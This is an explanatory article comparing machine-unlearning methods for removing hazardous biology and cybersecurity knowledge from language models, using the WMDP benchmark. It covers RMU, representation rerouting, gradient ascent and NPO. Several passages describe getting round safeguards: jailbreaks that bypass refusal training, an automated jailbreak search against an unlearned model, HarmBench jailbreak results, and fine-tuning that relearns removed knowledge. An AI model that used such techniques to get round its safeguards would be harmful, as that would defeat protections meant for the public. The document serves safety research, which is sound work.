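# How unlearning methods compare on the WMDP hazardous-knowledge benchmark

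## What does WMDP measure, and how is unlearning scored on it?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers use it to estimate how much a large language model knows that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and to compare machine unlearning methods, which are methods for removing that knowledge from the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the questions along with an unlearning method, and later teams have used the same test, often with the same starting model.

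### Why remove knowledge from a trained model

Language models learn from very large collections of text and pick up harmful material in the process. The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) until it declines dangerous requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and users can reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model cannot provide it. The Center for AI Safety makes the same distinction between suppressing and removing knowledge on its page *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is hard to establish whether a given method deletes knowledge or only hides it.

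A developer could instead filter hazardous text out of the training data before training starts. Li and colleagues argue that most people who work with a model have no say over that data, and that a customer who fine-tunes the model later can put the hazardous material back. A provider can apply unlearning last, just before opening the model to the public.

This timing suits a closed model, which an attacker reaches over the internet without access to its inner workings. But anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of their unlearned models, its cybersecurity score recovered. Researchers call this relearning, and Li and colleagues concede that unlearning on WMDP does not address it.

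Unlearning began as a privacy tool for deleting particular records from a model. WMDP tests the broader task of removing a whole field of knowledge, and the method may train only on sample texts from that field, never on the test questions. Much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses, since a security team needs to understand attacks to stop them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider serve the unlearned model to ordinary users and keep the original for approved ones, such as virologists and professional security testers.

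### Who wrote the questions, and why they are proxies

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built WMDP with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and consultants, including the biosecurity group SecureBio. The work cost over $200,000. For each field, the writers drew up a threat model describing the stages an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions about the knowledge each stage requires. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

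The 1,273 biology questions cover virology, viral vectors (engineered viruses that carry genes into cells), the history of biological weapons and research on making pathogens more dangerous. The 1,987 cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an intrusion, and just over 60% concern finding weaknesses and preparing to use them, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest stage. Many of these require interpreting code or network data, so the cybersecurity score probably reflects skill at reading code as well as stored facts. The 408 chemistry questions range from general facts about hazardous compounds, the largest group at 127, to their synthesis and transport.

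Li and colleagues did not want to publish the most dangerous facts in biology, so WMDP's questions test related knowledge instead. They divide knowledge into three bands. The lowest is ordinary science, which a model should keep, and the highest includes things like working instructions for a weapon, which don't belong in a public dataset. WMDP draws on the middle band, specialist knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, assuming that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose much of the highest band.

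While writing the biology questions, Li and colleagues set aside 122 as too sensitive to release and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is the main evidence for the claim that WMDP is a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but it is fairly narrow. It covers only biology and one unlearning method, and the private questions came from the same writing process and have the same format as the public ones.

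As part of the screening, two additional experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information, and lawyers helped the team check whether the release complied with US export controls.

Li and colleagues also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Many biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training, so a right answer may reflect memorisation more than understanding. Four-choice questions cannot show whether a model would give anyone practical help.

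WMDP measures all three fields, but Li and colleagues unlearn only biology and cybersecurity. They are unsure that unlearning chemistry would reduce risk enough to justify the loss of general ability. The chemistry questions can serve as a rough control, since a method aimed at the other two fields should not affect chemistry scores. Li and colleagues also have reservations about unlearning cybersecurity, where most knowledge is as useful to defenders as to attackers, and they consider biology the better candidate.

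The number of questions in WMDP has changed, which matters when comparing older results. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions, the number still on the Center for AI Safety's page. In April the team fixed formatting errors and dropped some cybersecurity questions that were too long to process conveniently. After comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it also dropped some biology questions with too little potential for misuse. These details come from the project's notes, which are copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Li and colleagues used the 3,668-question edition in their peer-reviewed paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

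### How a model gets its score

The test is zero-shot, meaning the model sees no worked examples. Each prompt consists of a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The scorer compares only the logits for A, B, C and D and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer.

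A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. For fields that a method has tried to remove, this percentage is called the forget accuracy. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 25%.

Under this procedure every model answers every question, because one of the four letters always has the highest logit. This holds even for a model that would refuse in conversation or can no longer write a sentence, so forget accuracy cannot distinguish a model that has lost only one subject from one that has broken down.

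Scores also shift with the wording of the prompt, so Li and colleagues use the same template for every model. They run open models through version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing program, and prompt GPT-4 by hand. Scores still changed slightly between the first and second editions of their paper. The unmodified Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, went from 65.5 to 63.7 on biology and from 42.9 to 44.0 on cybersecurity. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU went from 58.5 to 58.1 although the team had not revised that test, so some of the change probably came from the scoring set-up. A half-point gap between two papers is therefore not very meaningful.

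Some versions of the test don't score the model's logits. The one in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of model tests, asks for a written answer. A badly damaged model might not give a valid letter, so its score may differ from the one it would get from logits.

### The texts a method trains on

An unlearning method needs two bodies of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the behaviour to preserve.

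For biology, the forget set consists of scientific papers from PubMed, including papers from which the writers drew the WMDP questions. Unlearning methods are therefore given the sources of those questions, though not the questions themselves, which makes the test of generalisation easier than it may sound. SecureBio has distributed this corpus to applicants who promise, on a request form, to share it only with their named collaborators. The cybersecurity forget set comes from a keyword search of GitHub. Li and colleagues had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content and kept those that scored 9 or more.

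The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face lists about 24,500 entries in the biology set and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity set.

Li and colleagues also assembled a retain set for each field, using general biology papers for biosecurity and GitHub passages on topics such as databases and operating systems for cybersecurity. In their own training, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because closely related text tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned.

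Wikitext gives the method little indication of where hazardous virology ends and introductory virology begins, and Li and colleagues say this is why their method damages neighbouring subjects. They released the unused sets hoping that somebody would find a way to train on them.

### The general objective

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make small:

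$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and each 𝔼 is an average over the texts in one of the two sets. The forget loss is small when the model handles hazardous text badly, as defined by the method. The retain loss is small when the model treats ordinary text as it did before unlearning. The coefficient α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

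Methods differ mainly in how they define the two losses. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, computes them from the model's internal activations, while others use the words it predicts. A few methods don't add two losses together. Selective synaptic dampening, for example, a baseline in the RMU paper, finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them.

Values of α can't be compared across methods or models. After searching over settings, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for the larger Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. Lowering α generally reduces both forget accuracy and general ability, and more training steps or a higher learning rate can have the same effect. Each method can therefore produce a range of results, but a paper usually reports only one. Forget accuracy is informative only alongside the same model's general-ability scores.

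### What has to survive

The usual measure of general ability is MMLU, a four-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Li and colleagues score it the same way as WMDP, taking the choice with the highest logit as the model's answer. They report the overall average and results for four subjects close to the unlearned ones: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security.

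Like forget accuracy, MMLU can't detect a model that writes nonsense, since such a model can still pick the right letters. MT-Bench tests the writing itself. The model holds short multi-turn conversations, and a judge model, here a version of GPT-4, scores its replies for fluency and helpfulness. Li and colleagues give the top score as 9, but they report 9.13 for GPT-4, which fits a scale that runs to 10.

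### Where the models start, and what an ideal result would be

Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion parameters, became the standard model for these experiments. It is much smaller than current commercial systems, but *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses it as the starting model for WMDP. Li and colleagues measured the scores below on the 3,668-question edition before any unlearning. All are percentages except MT-Bench.

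| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 9.13 |

Zephyr-7B starts 38.7 points above the guessing level in biology and 19 points above it in cybersecurity. A ten-point drop therefore covers about a quarter of the distance to the guessing level in biology and more than half in cybersecurity, and averaging the two would hide this difference.

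In an ideal result, Zephyr-7B would fall to about 25 on the biology and cybersecurity sub-tests and keep its 58.1 on MMLU and its 7.33 on MT-Bench. A model that guessed would usually score within two and a half points of 25 on the biology questions and within two on the cybersecurity ones. A score far below 25 would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid right answers only if it can still distinguish them from wrong ones. The chemistry score should stay near 45.8. Scores in the neighbouring MMLU subjects should also stay near their starting values, 52.4 in virology and 65.0 in computer security, since those questions test the introductory knowledge that Li and colleagues want a model to keep.

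## How does RMU work, and what did the first comparison find?

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model so that its internal activations stop carrying useful information when it reads hazardous text. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Zephyr-7B), and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations, also called representations or hidden states. Each layer works only with the vectors from the layer before, so damage at an early layer affects every later layer.

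### The recipe

Li and colleagues start with two copies of the model, freezing one as a reference and training the other. They pick one layer, ℓ, and draw a random vector u with as many entries as an activation vector. Each entry comes from the range between 0 and 1, and the whole vector has length 1. They draw u once and keep it for the entire run. The two losses are then:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 \qquad\quad \ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2$$

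Here n is the number of tokens in a text x, h_θ(t) is the trained copy's activation for token t at layer ℓ, and h_frozen(t) is the reference copy's. The forget loss is small when the activations for all tokens in a hazardous text are near the same point, c·u, whatever the tokens mean. The constant c sets how far that point is from zero. The retain loss is small when the trained copy's activations on ordinary text stay close to the reference copy's.

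In each training step, the copy being trained processes a batch of hazardous text, and both copies process a batch of Wikitext, all only through layer ℓ. RMU then adjusts the weights of layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. To remove both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, steps alternate between text from the two fields. Skipping the layers after ℓ saves enough memory to run RMU on a 34-billion-parameter model.

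For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, a c of 6.5 and an α of 1,200. Choosing layer 7 means that training changes layers 5, 6 and 7 and leaves the other 29 alone. An α of 1,200 is less extreme than it looks because the two losses start at very different values. The retain loss starts at zero because the two copies of the model are identical. The forget loss starts much higher, since a token whose activation was zero would be at a squared distance of 6.5², or about 42, from its target. At this α, an average squared drift of only 0.035 on ordinary text adds the same amount to the total loss.

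Both losses use only activations, so training doesn't teach the model what to say instead when asked about a pathogen or an exploit. An RMU model therefore tends to give wrong answers or nonsense on hazardous prompts, where a refusal-trained model would decline.

### Why the later layers fail

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that RMU works by inflating activations on hazardous text in an early layer, which makes them hard for later layers to process. This is plausible because the later layers were trained on activations of ordinary size, and RMU does not retrain them.

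Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give a more formal account. They assume that training has worked, so that the activation of every hazardous token equals c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same vector for every token and learn almost nothing about the text from it. Treating those layers as roughly linear near c·u, they derive a normal distribution for the logits of the next token:

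$$\text{logits} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(W g(c\,u),\; \eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}\big)$$

In this formula, g is all the layers after ℓ, W is the matrix that turns final activations into logits, J describes how g responds to small changes near c·u, and η is the size of the random error. The centre of the distribution depends on the random vector, not the text, and the spread depends on how sharply the later layers respond near that vector. Dang and colleagues think a larger c could make the logits more random, but they acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

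To check the idea, they had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU these peak values were lower and varied less, so the model was less confident in what it wrote. This supports the general idea better than it supports the derivation, which depends on near-perfect steering. They also found that raising c aligned the activations more closely with u and lowered WMDP accuracy faster, but a large c greatly reduced MMLU accuracy.

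The same assumption may explain an early result on jailbreaks. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack, which searches for text to add to a prompt, against Yi-34B on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 search steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues point out that the search needs small changes to the prompt to produce measurable changes in the model's output. If every hazardous prompt leads to the same activation, the search has no such changes to guide it. If so, the attack's failure doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Two prompts are also a very small sample.

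Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the activations on half the questions. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. This is better evidence, though it covers only what a linear classifier can detect.

### From CUT to RMU

The first edition of the WMDP paper used a different method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which was meant to move the model towards a novice's state of knowledge. Li and colleagues ran the frozen model on a prompt describing it as a novice in some hazardous topic and on another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. They multiplied the difference by 50, added it to the model's original activation on hazardous text, and trained the model towards the sum. They prepared one difference vector for each keyword in a list and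 picked among them at random during training.

RMU replaces all of this with a single random vector. By the second edition, Li and colleagues had concluded that the method worked by making the activations grow, and a random vector can do that without keywords or paired prompts. RMU also drops the original activation from the target, so the target no longer preserves the differences between hazardous tokens.

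The change from CUT to RMU helped Yi-34B more than the smaller Zephyr-7B. On Yi-34B, CUT lowered MMLU by 3.9 points and MT-Bench by 0.54, while RMU lowered them by 2.0 and 0.06 with about the same forget accuracy. On Zephyr-7B the two methods were close. CUT's biology score was slightly lower than RMU's (29.3 against 31.2), but a gap that small means little across two editions of the test. CUT also needed very different values of α for the two models, 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, while RMU's values are much closer together.

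### The 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu proposed in 2023, raises the model's prediction loss on the forget texts, trains it towards unrelated answers, and keeps its behaviour on normal text close to the original's. SCRUB, from Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's predictions on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD, or selective synaptic dampening, shrinks selected weights.

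The table gives the scores from the second edition. All are percentages except MT-Bench.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| + LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| + SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| + SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| + RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B, original | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
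| + RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| + RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 32.5 points, about 84% of the 38.7-point gap between the original model and random guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. SCRUB closed about half of that gap and SSD about a third, and both reduced general ability far more. LLMU did worst, lowering biology accuracy by only 4.2 points but MMLU by 13.4. It also left the model unable to hold a conversation, with the lowest possible MT-Bench score of 1.00. The model still answered almost 60% of the biology questions correctly.

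After RMU, all three models still scored 6 to 9 points above random guessing in biology, a gap too large to be luck with 1,273 questions. The results on Yi-34B and Mixtral suggest that the method carries over to larger models, but Li and colleagues did not run the baselines on those two because the baselines had performed so poorly on Zephyr-7B.

### How fair was the comparison?

The gaps on Zephyr-7B are large enough that better tuning would probably not reverse the ranking. Still, the comparison is weaker evidence for RMU's superiority than it appears from the table.

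SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classification, where the usual task is to make a classifier forget specific training images that the developer can list, rather than a whole field of knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch for SCRUB, citing earlier work in which it did badly when most of the relevant training data was missing. They also had to adapt all three methods. For LLMU, they cut each training text to 200 characters, a small fraction of a scientific paper, and for SSD they replaced the original loss with a language-model loss.

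They tuned every method by grid search, trying each combination from a list of settings. The first edition describes 36 combinations each for LLMU and SSD and 18 main ones for SCRUB. For CUT, their own method at the time, they searched every layer from the third to the last, five training lengths and values of α from 1 to 10,000. Authors usually know best how to tune their own method, and CUT also seems to have had the widest search.

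The first edition contains two rows of SCRUB results for Zephyr-7B. Their scores on biology, cybersecurity and MMLU are within two points, but their MT-Bench scores are 7.09 and 1.43. The second edition reports 1.43. The two rows may come from different settings, or one may be a mistake. If 7.09 was correct for some setting, SCRUB could remove about half of the model's measurable biology knowledge while leaving it able to write fluently, which would make SCRUB a much stronger baseline than the one in the table.

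The comparison also included no preference-based methods, which treat hazardous text as an answer the model should avoid. This was largely because negative preference optimization, the best-known example, appeared in spring 2024, after the first edition. The baselines that RMU beat were therefore one method designed for language models and two borrowed from vision. The comparison also had no separate baseline for the simplest combination, raising the loss on forget texts while lowering it on retain texts.

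### Chemistry as a check on selectivity

RMU passes the rough control that the chemistry questions provide. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 on them before RMU and 45.8 after it.

In the first edition, the baselines lowered the original model's chemistry score from 44.2 to 39.3 (LLMU), 39.6 (SCRUB) and 35.9 (SSD). SSD lost 8.3 points in chemistry and 10.3 in biology, so it did nearly as much damage to a field it was not meant to change. CUT, RMU's predecessor, lost 3.7 points in chemistry, so RMU's unchanged score is an improvement on CUT as well.

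The total could stay the same even if the model's answers changed, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. With 408 questions, the check would also miss a small loss. Chemistry is also fairly far from the subjects of the forget texts, and RMU's scores fall sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are closer to them.

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove groups of MMLU subjects from Zephyr-7B, training on open-licence textbooks. They then tested a related subject that the model should have kept. When they removed law, accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, accuracy on the economics questions fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while econometrics fell by only 4.4 points. RMU seems to separate fields that use different vocabulary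 much better than fields that share it.

### Adaptive RMU

RMU depends heavily on the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and applied the method to each layer of Zephyr-7B from the third to the last. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them toward the target. In later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training left their length unchanged while the forget loss failed to settle.

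Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the constant c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

$$c \;\rightarrow\; \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x) \rVert_2$$

If β is greater than 1, the target is always longer than the original activation. They tested β at 2, 3, 5 and 10, reported results for 5, and left the retain loss unchanged. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) therefore treats RMU and Adaptive RMU as one family whose members differ only in the length of the random target.

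At layer 7, Adaptive RMU scored 23.7 on biology, 26.5 on cybersecurity and 55.0 on MMLU, while ordinary RMU scored 28.8, 28.8 and 56.8 in the same team's run. The reported improvement in unlearning was thus 5.1 points in biology and 2.3 in cybersecurity, with a 1.8-point drop on MMLU. Across layers 11 to 31, where ordinary RMU works poorly, the average improvement was larger, at 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity.

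The layer-7 result matters most to developers, because they can choose a layer where RMU works, but the gain there is harder to interpret. Raising c in ordinary RMU also lowers forget accuracy at the expense of MMLU, so Adaptive RMU may only have moved to another point on the same trade-off. Dang and colleagues compared the two methods at one value each of c and β, and settling the question would require a range of both. They also did not test fluency on MT-Bench, and they copied the scores for LLMU, SCRUB and SSD from the WMDP paper instead of rerunning those methods.

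The clearer benefit is in tuning, because a single β can serve many layers, while ordinary RMU needs a search over c for every candidate layer. Dang and colleagues still chose β by grid search, however. Both versions remain in use, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on them as its main baselines.

### Representation rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from RMU but drop the random target. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), compares the trained model's activation on harmful text with the original model's activation on the same text and penalises any similarity in direction:

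$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_{\text{frozen}}}{\lVert h_\theta \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}} \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss stops at 0, so training does not push the activation on to the opposite direction. The retain loss is the distance between old and new activations, much as in RMU. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with both losses weighted equally. It changes small add-on weight matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of three whole layers, and the loss applies at layers 10 and 20.

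RR has no c to tune, which was one of the motives for it. RMU sends the activations of all hazardous tokens to one point, while RR only requires each token's activation to move away from its own original direction. Tokens could therefore stay distinct after RR, and in principle some information could survive in a rotated form. The difference may be smaller in practice. Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew dramatically after RR, although the loss ignores their length, so RR may also disrupt later layers partly by making activations larger.

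"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers", which introduced RR, reports that training failed to converge when RMU's loss was used in the paper's own set-up. One possible reason is that RMU's target has a fixed, short length, which suits early layers according to Dang and colleagues, whereas RR acts at layers 10 and 20. Drawing a new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive and failed if they were centred on zero. This is probably because two long vectors with entries drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so the targets mostly agree from step to step, whereas zero-centred vectors point in unrelated directions and cancel out. RMU's "random" direction is therefore less arbitrary than it sounds, since all the possible draws point in similar directions.

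Zou and colleagues designed RR to stop a model from producing harmful answers, so the gains they report are mainly on harmful requests. They trained it on harmful replies, with ordinary conversations as the retain set, and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Averaged over ten conditions, compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 for both models, though they hardly reflect refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama model.

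A model with low compliance on HarmBench may still have high forget accuracy, because forget accuracy doesn't take refusals into account. To use RR for unlearning, a team has to replace the harmful replies with WMDP's forget texts. The choice of texts matters. Zou and colleagues found that RR protected best against the kinds of harm in its training set, and that training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less well against other harms than training on a broad one.

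## How do gradient-based and preference-based methods lower WMDP accuracy?

RMU and RR compute their losses from a model's activations. Other methods use the model's output, training the model to give hazardous text a lower probability. The simplest, gradient ascent, damages the model too much to be used alone, and GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO are successive attempts to limit that damage. DPO and IDK+AP train the model to refuse hazardous questions.

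Much of the evidence for these losses comes from TOFU, a set of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget some of them, usually 1%, 5% or 10%. They can also train a second model without those authors and compare the two with a statistical test, whose p-value is called forget quality. A value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting, and 1 is a perfect match. WMDP has no such comparison model because retraining a whole language model without the hazardous texts is too expensive.

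### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, its forget loss is:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the text y after the prompt x. In TOFU, x is a question and y is its answer. When the forget set is plain text, y is the passage.

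The prediction loss has no upper limit, so ℓ_GA has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the probability lowers ℓ_GA by 2.3, whether the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Training on ℓ_GA therefore has no natural stopping point.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. Using a simple classifier, the paper shows that the gradient stays the same size even for an example the model has already forgotten, so each step moves the weights about as far as the last. On TOFU, the model's general ability fell quickly to zero and its output turned to gibberish, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. When the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step. Stopping early would help, but the best time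 to stop varied between runs with no clear pattern.

The closest example of gradient ascent on hazardous knowledge is LLMU, the baseline in the WMDP paper that combines it with two other terms. LLMU reduced Zephyr-7B's general ability far more than its biology knowledge.

### GradDiff

GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\ell_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{retain}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

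The coefficient λ plays the same role as α in RMU, but the retain term only trains the model to predict the retain texts well.

The retain term protects the model for a while, but it does not bound the forget term, so the total loss can still fall without limit. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors on a model that scored 0.62 on general ability. The score fell to 0.00 after gradient ascent and to 0.56 after GradDiff. Forget quality stayed below 0.01 for both, so neither method produced a model close to one that had never seen those authors.

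Some of GradDiff's bad reputation may come from poor tuning. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that carefully tuned variants of gradient ascent can outperform many newer methods. To compare methods fairly, they blend the weights of the original and unlearned models until performance on other data recovers, then measure how much the blended model has forgotten. In their opening example, gradient ascent removed more knowledge and NPO preserved more, but NPO removed more once they had equalised what the two models kept. Their candidate metrics exclude multiple-choice accuracy, so the argument doesn't apply directly to WMDP scores.

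Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, ran GradDiff and eleven other methods on WMDP. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and trained it for 125 steps, using biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. They chose λ between 1 and 5. Besides multiple-choice accuracy, they measured the entailment score, the share of free-text answers that a judge model finds to contain the correct answer. GradDiff lowered this score from 0.70 to 0.03, which could mean that the model lost the knowledge or that it can no longer write a sensible answer to any question.

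### NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from preference training, in which developers show a model two replies to the same prompt and train it to favour one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular version, the loss for one pair is:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

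The preferred reply is y_w and the rejected reply is y_l. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. Training lowers this loss by making y_w more likely, or y_l less likely, than it was in the original model.

Zhang and colleagues treat each forget text as a rejected reply with no preferred partner. They drop the y_w term and multiply the loss by 2. With r for the ratio of the new probability to the original one, the NPO loss is:

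$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At the start the two models are identical and r is 1. As the model forgets, r falls towards 0 and so does the loss, which can go no lower. Differentiating gives:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{NPO}} = \underbrace{\frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}}_{\text{weight}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

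The second factor is the gradient of ℓ_GA, so NPO is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model moves away from the reference.

Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.2, and β is 1. The table tracks this answer as training lowers its probability.

| Probability now | Ratio r | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
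| 0.2 | 1 | −1.61 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.30 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | −3.91 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | −6.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent has a weight of 1 in every row. Its loss drops by 2.30 when the answer's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and by another 2.30 when it falls from 0.02 to 0.002. The NPO loss drops by 1.20 over the first interval but only 0.17 over the second, so lowering the probability further reduces the loss only a little, and the retain term has more influence.

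β determines how soon the weight shrinks. As β approaches 0, NPO approaches gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, which is within the range Fan, Liu and colleagues searched for NPO on TOFU, the weight in the last row would be 0.77 instead of 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's weight slows the drift in a small logistic regression model. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the model still drifts. The proof assumes that the forget examples barely overlap, which is a strong assumption for a language model. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that reached meaningful forget quality for 10% of the authors while preserving most of the model's general ability.

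Their paper has no WMDP results, but other researchers soon adopted the loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it as a widely used baseline. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines it with sharpness-aware training to make unlearned knowledge harder to relearn.

### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues trace two of NPO's weaknesses to the reference model. At the start, r is 1 for every text, so the weight is close to 1 everywhere and NPO's early steps are nearly plain gradient ascent. In their TOFU runs, NPO lost more general ability in the early epochs than SimNPO did.

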